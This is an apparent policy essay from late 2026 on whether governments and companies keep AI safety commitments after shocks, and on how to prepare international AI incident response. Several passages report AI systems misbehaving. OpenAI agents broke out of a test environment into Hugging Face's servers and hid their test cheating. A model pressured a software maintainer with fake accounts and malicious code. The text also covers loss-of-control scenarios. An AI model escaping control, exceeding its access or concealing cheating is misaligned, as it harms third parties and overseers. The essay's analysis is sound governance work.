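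Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already installed and added public risk reports every three to six months. It has not ruled out pausing. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits Anthropic to delaying development of a very capable model if it cannot make a strong case for safety and it has either a clear lead over all its competitors or strong evidence that they have all made such a case themselves. Neither condition covers the situation Anthropic is most worried about, in which a less careful competitor is close behind.

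According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders think this counts as breaking a promise, and some now consider all such commitments worthless. Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to think that admitting the limits was better than keeping a pledge the company would not follow. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

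Both views have merit, because the current safeguards have not weakened but the promise about future ones has. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for competition. Anthropic could change its policy while risking little beyond its reputation, whereas leaving INPO has serious consequences for a member.

### Did fear fade?

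The commitments have weakened, but fading fear explains little of this. In Pew Research Center polls, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50 per cent in 2025.

Averaging the months in the table is not useful either. Trump's revocation, the Paris summit, the missed Seoul deadline and both name changes all fall between January and June 2025. These events are not independent, because Trump's return to power changed what other governments and companies expected from Washington. If the election had gone differently, several of the commitments might have lasted years longer.

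The EU and Anthropic each revised their commitments shortly before keeping them was likely to become burdensome. The EU's high-risk rules were days from taking effect, and Anthropic wrote that it wanted to change its policy before its models reached the higher levels. This fits Downs's issue-attention cycle. A commitment can look durable for years simply because the burden of keeping it hasn't begun.

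### The alarms of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses that the company limited its release. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington. Trump planned to sign an executive order in response but postponed it on 21 May because he disliked parts of it, according to California Insider. He signed a revised version on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement, whereas Biden's order had come 11 months after ChatGPT's release.

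The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order rules out mandatory licensing, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that it does not compel companies to share anything.

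PPC Land describes the order as a revival of the safety review that Trump had abolished. The new version is formally weaker, because Biden's reporting rule was mandatory. But the government had rejected AI regulation, and it returned to checking models within 17 months, once it was worried about a specific danger. It could also draw on CAISI's existing staff and experience, which would have been hard to rebuild in eight weeks.

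The government soon went further than the order. In June it abruptly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a later Mythos model, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. Critics from both left and right concluded that the voluntary scheme was really a licensing system, including the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and the Foundation for American Innovation in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

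Officials finished the framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. This secrecy will make any decay hard to detect, because if officials stop asking companies to hold models back, there may be no repeal or missed deadline to notice.

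In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing another model, Claude Mythos 5, with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) says no harm resulted. The episode was therefore a warning shot rather than a serious AI incident.

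OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pause lasted 11 days, which was long enough if the new safeguards work. A better test than its length is whether OpenAI still trains without live internet access in 2028, when doing so may put it at a disadvantage. At present, most of what outsiders know about these safeguards comes from OpenAI itself.

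### What followed the new alarms

The table separates what governments and companies have promised since June from what is legally binding and what is already happening.

| Measure | Promise | Legal force | In operation by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June | Government access to some models before release | Binds agencies, not companies | Framework finished, informal limits on some releases |
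| US industry accord of September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | None | Up to each company |
| OpenAI's new safeguards | No live internet in frontier training, fast shutdown | Company policy | In use, according to OpenAI |
| US–China dialogue | Talks and a channel for AI incidents | None | Announced, with few details |
| Paris Call | Outside testing and shared alerts | None | Signed |
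| UN appeal | Global framework within a year | None | No framework yet |
| Bills in Congress | Audits and incident reports, or a ban on superintelligence | None | Not enacted |

Six AI companies joined the American accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

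After a summit in September, the United States also announced a dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). When Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. Judging by nuclear arms control, the channel is more likely to last than any limit on AI systems would be. But China has suspended military talks with the United States before, so it might not answer on the channel when relations are at their worst.

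On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the alerts would miss many serious incidents.

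Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to work toward that deadline. Chesterman recalls that governments discussing AI at a UN summit in 2024 did not want an ambitious new institution and had no money for one.

Congress could give some of these promises legal force. In June two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill. EY reports that it would require outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection at companies developing the most advanced models. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill that, according to Reason, would outlaw superintelligent AI. Neither is law, and any bill this Congress has not passed when it ends on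 3 January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next one.

It is too early to say whether the 2026 measures will last. The oldest, Trump's June order, is six months old, and several others are weeks old. None of the commitments from 2023 and 2024 had clearly weakened after six months either. In April 2024, Biden's order was in force, Anthropic's pause pledge was intact and a second safety summit was about to meet in Seoul.

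## How long might a serious AI incident hold governments' attention?

The AI measures of 2026 are too recent to show how long governments would stay concerned after a serious AI incident. Earlier shocks give a rough idea of how quickly governments can agree on binding measures, and polls taken after September 11 suggest how much public concern may remain by the time they do.

### From shock to binding act

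| Shock | Binding measure | Time to adoption | Time to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | UN Resolution 1373 | 17 days | 17 days |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | PATRIOT Act | 45 days | 45 days |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Notification convention | 5 months | 6 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited test ban | 9 months | Almost 12 months |
| Lehman Brothers' collapse, September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 22 months | 22 months |
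| WHO's global alert on SARS, March 2003 | Revised Health Regulations | 26 months | 51 months |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol | 28 months | 43 months |
| COVID-19, December 2019 | Pandemic Agreement | 65 months | Not yet in force |

In some of these cases, governments adopted binding measures sooner. Congress authorised military force three days after the September 11 attacks and passed a bank rescue law 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, almost a year before they adopted the Pandemic Agreement.

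The four fastest measures took between 17 days and nine months. The PATRIOT Act needed approval from only one legislature, and Resolution 1373 needed it only from the Security Council. The Chernobyl convention required governments to send warnings, and the test ban still allowed underground testing. The four slowest measures took from just under two years to more than five, and they set rules for whole industries or for every country's health system.

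If a serious AI incident followed the same pattern, governments might agree within about nine months on a narrow measure, such as a duty to warn each other about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. A broad treaty limiting what companies may build would take at least two years and perhaps more than five.

The table includes only shocks that led to a binding measure, so this range is not a forecast. The six international measures took a median of about 18 months. Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the West African Ebola epidemic produced no new treaty. Counting them as cases that never reached one raises the median to 28 months. With three more failures, half the cases would have no end date, and the median could not be calculated. The starting dates are also debatable. The test ban came nine months after the Cuban crisis, but governments had been negotiating since 1958.

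Public concern may fall a long way before a broad treaty is ready. After the September 11 attacks, the share of Americans who named terrorism as the top problem in Gallup's polls halved in about nine months and then declined more slowly. On that curve, about two thirds of the peak remains after five months and a third after 26 months, the time the Health Regulations took. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, so an AI incident that did less harm would probably hold the public's attention for less time. But governments can keep working after the public loses interest, as the pandemic negotiators did for two years after WHO declared the emergency over.

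### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to see why some warning shots lead to international agreements. It concluded that agreement is more likely if five conditions hold beforehand. The right-hand column below is a rough judgement of how far AI meets them.

| Condition | After Chernobyl | AI in late 2026 |
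|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | The IAEA could call meetings and draft treaties | Partly met: national testing institutes, but no equivalent of the IAEA |
| Clear attribution | Fallout traced to one reactor | Met if the developer admits responsibility, otherwise doubtful |
| Cross-border harm | Contamination across Europe | Partly met: intrusions abroad, but little visible damage |
| Aligned politics | Soviet leaders were becoming more open | Mostly unmet |
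| Available solutions | Voluntary guidelines to build on | Mostly met for American law, not for a treaty |

The ozone case fits these conditions less well than the study suggests. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole, and DuPont's substitutes were still years from the market. So governments can reach an agreement even when some conditions are only partly met. The study also uses well-known cases whose outcomes were already clear, which makes it easier to find conditions that seem to explain those outcomes.

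In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model when its AI agents broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

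OpenAI disclosed the break-in, so there was little doubt whose agents were responsible, but legal blame is less clear. A campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law in September, and OpenAI says the case has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, pointed out that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent.

Other incidents would be harder to attribute. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, of which 211 involved malicious actors, and warns that it may be unclear whether harm comes from an AI system or from its user, owner or manufacturer. A pandemic that someone started with an AI system's help would be especially hard to attribute. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) notes that proving an AI system's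 role might depend on whether a company had kept the relevant conversations and was willing to search them.

AI incidents can easily cross borders. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. In a worse case, copies of an uncontrolled system might be running in many countries at once. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that to contain such a system effectively, any country would have to cooperate with others or violate their sovereignty. But few people outside the affected organisations have noticed any harm so far, whereas after Chernobyl many Europeans worried about their milk and vegetables.

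The lack of institutions is a more serious gap. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. A crisis can lead governments to create the institutions they lack, and Chesterman argues that major changes to global institutions require a crisis, citing the IAEA's origins in the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But the IAEA was not founded until 1957, 12 years after the bombings. It could help governments agree on the Chernobyl conventions in five months because it had already existed for almost three decades.

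A technical body can be much quicker to set up. In 1988 a self-copying program spread out of control across the early internet. The incident led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*. The American defence research agency could create the team within weeks because it did not need to persuade other governments.

Legislators now have more proposals to choose from than they did in July. On 23 July, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that a new bill would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. By early December there were three more detailed bills, described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strictest, the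 SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast the companies' models improve. Most of the Act's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, by which time public concern might have fallen considerably.

Events since July also show how hard it is to tell when a policy window has closed. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". Two weeks later, they reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the elections. They were right that Congress would not act in time, but interest in legislation then grew.

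Still, more than four months after the break-in became public, Congress has passed no legislation in response, although it passed the PATRIOT Act in about a third of that time after 9/11. On 9 September, California enacted two laws on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors, but legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, so the incident can at most have helped them pass.

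### What if the danger keeps growing?

The SARS outbreak ended and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but the threat behind an AI incident would probably not recede in the same way, because companies would still be building more capable systems. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring and controlling them.

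The earlier model of cooperation assumed that perceived risk falls toward a settled level, f. If people come to see AI as more dangerous as it improves, that level rises. Suppose it rises by g percentage points a year. Perceived risk after t years is then

p(t) = f + gt + (p0 − f)e^(−λt)

The second term is the growing concern about the technology, and the last is the remaining alarm about the incident, which shrinks over time. The table uses the same invented numbers as before and assumes that governments cooperate while perceived risk is above 3 per cent.

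| Yearly rise in the settled level | Perceived risk falls below 3 per cent | It rises above 3 per cent again |
|---|---|---|
| None | After 4.3 years | Never |
| 0.1 points | After 5.2 years | After 19.9 years |
| 0.15 points | After 6.1 years | After 12.6 years |
| 0.2 points | Never | – |

Small differences in how fast concern grows have a large effect. If it grows by 0.15 points a year, cooperation lapses for more than six years before people are worried enough to restart it, but above about 0.18 points a year it never lapses. Hobbhahn told the senators that leading companies might have fully automated AI researchers within two years. If AI capabilities grow as quickly as he expects, six years without cooperation could be very harmful.

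However, the benefits of AI may grow too. If restrictions mean giving up more while the expected loss stays the same, the threshold for cooperation rises. If it also rose by 0.2 points a year, the rise would cancel the growth in concern, and cooperation would again end after 4.3 years. There are already signs of resistance to restrictions. In September President Trump promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry's growth, and four subscribers sued AI companies over their leaders' support for a slowdown, arguing that this support broke competition law.

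Repeated minor incidents may also leave people less alert to the danger. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling", because each step is so small that people get used to it. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) describes several incidents that had little lasting effect. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful attacks. The news made front pages, but the urgency faded within a month. A hacker then used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but this received far less coverage.

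The essay suggests that the Hugging Face break-in attracted more attention partly because AI companies stressed its importance. Anthropic had described Claude Mythos Preview's escape from its test environment earlier in the year deep in a 244-page document. The explanation is plausible, but the effect of the companies' emphasis is hard to separate from that of the break-in's seriousness. The essay acknowledges that OpenAI's model had discovered and exploited a previously unknown software flaw.

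People do not always grow used to repeated harm. In Gallagher's study, insurance purchases rose again when a second flood struck the same community. Concern also grew in September 2026 as AI companies disclosed further intrusions. Incidents may be more likely to renew concern if they disrupt ordinary life. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression on the wider public. In 2021 criminals compromised only the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and the resulting queues and panic buying led the White House to get involved.

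### When a shock starts a race

A shock can hold governments' attention for years without making them cooperate. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year Congress created NASA and passed a law providing about $1 billion for education over four years, much of it for science, mathematics and foreign languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, roughly tripled by 1959.

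This was a quick response by the standards of the first table, but it was meant to help the United States catch up. Agreement on limits came much later. The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, opened for signature in January 1967, more than nine years after the launch.

An AI incident could be seen as another Chernobyl, which revealed a weakness that many countries shared, or as another Sputnik, which revealed a rival's strength. If an American company lost control of its own system, other governments might worry that the same could happen to them. If China used AI to disable American infrastructure, Congress would be more likely to demand better American AI than a treaty. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* therefore argues that an incident must turn people against further AI development, a condition missing from The Option Space's list. It expects military successes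 not to meet this condition, because generals who see that AI works will want more of it.

Even a serious AI incident can strengthen the case for racing to build more advanced AI. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) gives the example of a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, after which AI companies might argue that the world needs more advanced AI to defend against the next one.

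Senators discussed the Hugging Face break-in partly in terms of competition with China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that if the United States paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. Both could be right, since China might restrict AI agents at home while still trying to build the most capable models.

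The White House responded to the summer's incidents without slowing the AI race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the September industry accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the accord requires independent auditors, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire them.

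### Would a warning shot help?

Some people expect an incident to make governments open to restrictions they would otherwise refuse. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to assume that a catastrophe would come without warning. AI systems now have uneven abilities, so one could misbehave in public while it is still too weak to do irreversible harm. Hobbhahn told senators that recent incidents "are our warning shots" and that the world might not be so lucky next time.

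In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that a serious AI incident would achieve much. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of more advanced AI. He used COVID-19 as a test. After the pandemic, he wanted governments to ban research that alters viruses to study how they might become more dangerous. He thought this should have been easy, because only a few researchers had a stake in the work. But he wrote that the people trying to change pandemic policy had been able to do "approximately nothing". He expected coordination on AI to be much harder, because AI has far richer defenders and the case against it is more abstract.

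Readers replied that COVID-19 was only one example, and that governments had also acted after September 11, fixed computer systems before 2000, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Another reader with experience of British policy had found it fairly easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so ordinary competence would not be enough.

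Policy on virus research has changed somewhat since then. By 2025 the American government seemed inclined to stop funding the riskiest experiments, according to If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book Soares co-wrote. But the site reported almost no international coordination, which an AI treaty would need.

A reader of Soares's original essay suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down even if government policy did not change. Something like this happened in September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to slow development. Soares was therefore probably too pessimistic about how much a near miss could affect companies. His doubts about governments have so far proved more accurate, since no country has yet accepted a binding international limit in response to the break-in.

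Others argue that an event becomes a warning shot only when people interpret it as one. The writer Gwern, quoted in a discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same event shows a dangerous system or a minor bug that the company can easily fix. Holly Elmore, who wrote the essay, says ChatGPT convinced her that human-level AI would arrive in her lifetime. She thinks it affected her so strongly because she had already spent years working out what such a system would mean.

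This would explain why the same event can leave one legislator unmoved and prompt another to write a bill. It also means a shock may mostly help whoever already has a plan. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how some American officials wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before September 11 and used the attacks to justify it, although Iraq had not carried them out. Politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to justify a ban on much more advanced systems, or something that has little to do with AI safety.

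Many people who want strict limits on AI think it reckless to wait for an incident, because the first unmistakable one might kill a great many people or come too late for anyone to respond. If Anyone Builds It argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy first attempt that humans could stop. The disasters people survive would involve weaker systems, and the public might draw the wrong lesson from them.

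*Warning shots* (2026), from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that governments do not need a disaster to act on AI. Politicians could usually wait for one because their own lives were not at risk, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. The essay compares AI to nuclear weapons, because governments understood how destructive those could be before anyone had detonated one.

That comparison supports only part of the argument. Governments recognised the danger early, and after the war the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted nuclear disarmament. But they did not agree on a binding limit on testing until 1963, 18 years after the war ended and after a crisis that nearly led to another. Governments have sometimes acted without a disaster, as when 12 countries agreed in 1959 to keep military bases and weapons tests out of Antarctica. But those countries had little at stake there,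 whereas limits on AI would already mean large losses for AI companies and their governments.

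## What should be prepared before an AI incident and agreed first after it?

Governments that refuse to limit AI today can still prepare for a time when they might agree to. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreement close to impossible for now, and calls preparing for a crisis second-best. Chesterman and Hall (2026) argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that governments should start building an international AI agency immediately. The disagreement matters less for the next few years than it seems, because a new agency would need most of the same preparations.

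### What can exist beforehand

Draft agreements can save time. The United States led work on a full draft for cutting HFCs years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty in 2016. Chatham House recommends similar drafts for AI that fix the main duties in advance and include separate modules negotiators can choose to fit the crisis. But a draft helps only where governments are nearly ready to agree. Negotiators have long had drafts of the Pandemic Agreement's annex and still cannot finish it.

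A ready draft can also help people who wanted its contents for other reasons. Officials had proposed several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress passed them after the September 11 attacks. A large AI company could likewise promote a licensing scheme that its smaller competitors cannot afford. Publishing drafts early would give opponents time to find such provisions. It would also give poorer countries a say, which they largely lacked when richer ones rewrote financial rules after 2008.

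Named contacts are easier to arrange than treaties, but governments still have to agree when to use them. Two days after the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents in September 2026, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) said the channel was still a concept, with no agreement on who decides which incidents are serious enough to report. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

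Huxiu also retells a CNN report of a near miss that spring. American military analysts used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst rejected the finding. Neither government has publicly connected this episode with the new channel, but a phone call might keep a mistake like this from leading to a fight.

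Investigators and money also need to be in place before an incident. Congress took more than seven months to fund the response to Zika, and an AI investigation could not wait that long. A standing reserve, or a fee on large AI developers, would let investigators start work without a new funding vote.

### Which abilities would governments need?

Governments often rank threats by likelihood and prepare for those at the top. From 2008 to 2020, pandemic influenza topped Britain's list, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose instead identifying the abilities that would help in many different crises.

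They collected 28 scenarios involving loss of control over an AI system, the use of AI to seize power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only familiar dangers, they varied the scenarios by set characteristics, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They also listed 65 government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, each consisting of an action and a target.

For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers yes or no to whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could do it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores how much the capability would help and how much it would harm others. Officials can apply different rules to the same ratings. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in most scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might fund only those that could change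 the outcome.

Mengesha and colleagues have tested the method on only 13 of the 65 capabilities, using their own judgement. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under most ranking rules. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for containing a deployed model. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation, and some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once.

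These results are too thin to base a budget on. However, the recommendation to name a lead institution for each type of crisis costs so little to follow that governments need not wait for better data. Mengesha and colleagues also want governments to revisit their scenarios at agreed points. In the years after September 11, the United States wrote 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism. These scenarios kept shaping the country's preparations long after the threats had changed.

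### When should a government raise the alarm?

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, offer a procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An official asks eight questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does the law exclude this field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Is it one of a few types that need an immediate alarm, such as a developer losing control of its system?
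4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is it?
6. Will containing it require other countries' help?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that exists elsewhere?

Depending on the answers, the official escalates the incident, alerts other governments or discards it. Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten incidents and got five escalations, two alerts and three discards.

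The list of immediate alarms follows the International Health Regulations, under which a country must report even one case of smallpox. AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, must be reported only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Gomez and colleagues also criticise thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage, because they miss moderate harm. European financial rules set lower thresholds, including 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

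The procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and officials may know just as little early in a real emergency. It would probably also discard the cargo ship incident, because it follows laws that exclude military AI. The American and Chinese governments would therefore need a separate definition for their channel.

### How should governments collect reports?

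A reporting system can help people learn from mistakes or help regulators punish them, but it rarely does both well. Wei and Heim (2025) concluded this in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* after comparing nine American industries. A pilot who expects to be punished for admitting an error has a reason to hide it. The American aviation regulator therefore lets NASA, which has no power over airlines, run a confidential reporting system. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

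American railways set up a copy of the aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI companies may behave more like the railways, since they compete fiercely and already withhold technical details. Wei and Heim suggest that mandatory reports may suit severe incidents, with a short notice first and details later. Voluntary channels could collect reports of near misses, which are far more common. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and less than 1 per cent did major harm.

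Some evidence suggests that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. When American states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 per cent on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. Too many rules also cause trouble. Twenty-two federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, and these sometimes duplicate each other. Wei and Heim did not calculate whether the benefits of AI reporting would exceed its costs.

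In December 2025, 36 experts from government, industry, universities and campaign groups discussed AI incidents at the Athens Roundtable, held that year in London. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises their ideas, which gathered support but were not a consensus. It recommends that governments:

- require reports of severe incidents and protect whistleblowers
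- register AI systems in high-stakes uses, so that investigators can find out which system was involved
- make companies show that they can respond to an incident before they release a high-risk system
- define emergency powers, including the conditions for using them
- let companies share safety information without breaking competition law.

The experts disagreed about how much to require of companies before any harm occurs. Some wanted companies to plan for plausible incidents before releasing a system, because some harms cannot be undone. Others thought such rules would be speculative and hard to defend politically. Europe postponed its rules for high-risk AI days before they were due to take effect, which lends the second view some support. Light requirements, such as keeping logs and holding drills, seem more likely to survive.

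The Future Society also points out that national AI safety institutes have expertise but no enforcement powers, and that companies might stop cooperating voluntarily if the institutes enforced rules. It recommends that the institutes advise and leave enforcement to regulators.

### The first days after an invented blackout

Suppose four neighbouring countries use the same AI system to balance their power grids. One evening it disconnects several major lines, and 60 million people lose power. Engineers restore most of the supply within two days, but about 200 people die. The developer is in a fifth country. Nobody knows whether the system malfunctioned, was taken over by hackers or acted against its instructions. Three weeks earlier, the system had disconnected a substation by mistake, and the local operator had fixed the problem without telling anyone.

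The order of action below is an inference from earlier cases, and nobody has tested it.

**Operators should switch to manual control and preserve the evidence.** Xiyue's *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (2026), an early proposal posted for criticism, would give the developer six hours to secure its logs and record which version of the model was running. Independent evaluators would check the developer's account during the first day, and officials, not engineers, would then decide what risks to accept. In a blackout, operators have to restore power first, but they could copy the AI system's records as they disconnect it.

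The reason to delay explanations is that early ones can be wrong, as they were after the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Within hours, Canadian officials blamed lightning in New York State and then a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Investigators later traced the blackout to Ohio, where power lines had touched trees and alarm software had failed.

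**A government should notify others within a day, on suspicion alone.** Other countries using the same system would need to disconnect it before anyone had proved it was at fault, and they should not have to discover the danger for themselves, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. False alarms would be embarrassing, but much less harmful than another blackout.

**Technical experts should be able to talk directly.** In May 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. An independent researcher stopped its spread by registering a web address, while companies and officials shared information informally. Wilkinson and colleagues say the international follow-up was weak partly because no institution had jurisdiction.

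**Emergency powers should be brief.** Officials might order every operator to suspend the AI system involved in an incident for 30 days, subject to court review. A leader could abuse such a power by shutting down a critic's services or a favoured company's competitor. The law should therefore set out in advance the conditions for using it, and only the legislature should be able to extend it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them, and successive presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

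### The first six months

The first treaty should be narrow enough for governments to adopt within months, as the Chernobyl notification convention was. It should only require governments to notify each other and cooperate with a joint investigation. These requirements should cover near misses, such as the substation error, because the Three Mile Island accident also followed a near miss whose lesson was never passed on to the crew.

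A narrow treaty also addresses much of Romano's worry about hasty laws. Mistakes in drafting a duty to send warnings would mostly waste officials' time, but a badly drafted limit on AI could keep useful systems out of hospitals and power stations for years. Governments would probably demand an exemption for military systems, as they did after Chernobyl, and a quick agreement may require accepting one.

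The investigators should not be able to impose penalties. The American board that investigates transport accidents has no regulatory power, and Wei and Heim report that this makes companies more willing to take part. Countries can also investigate jointly. The United States and Canada set up a joint investigation within days of the 2003 blackout and published its final report, with 46 recommendations, less than eight months later.

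A small standing secretariat should take over before the investigation ends, so that governments have an institution ready for the next emergency, as they had the IAEA after Chernobyl. Chatham House suggests basing response teams in the network of national AI safety institutes, perhaps starting with allies that already share intelligence. Starting with allies would be quick, but teams drawn only from them would leave out China. The secretariat should at least be open to any country that accepts the duty to notify.

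Members should pay for the secretariat on a fixed scale, agreed for several years at a time, as richer countries pay into the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. Developers could pay instead, but the secretariat would then depend on companies it might have to investigate.

### The first two years

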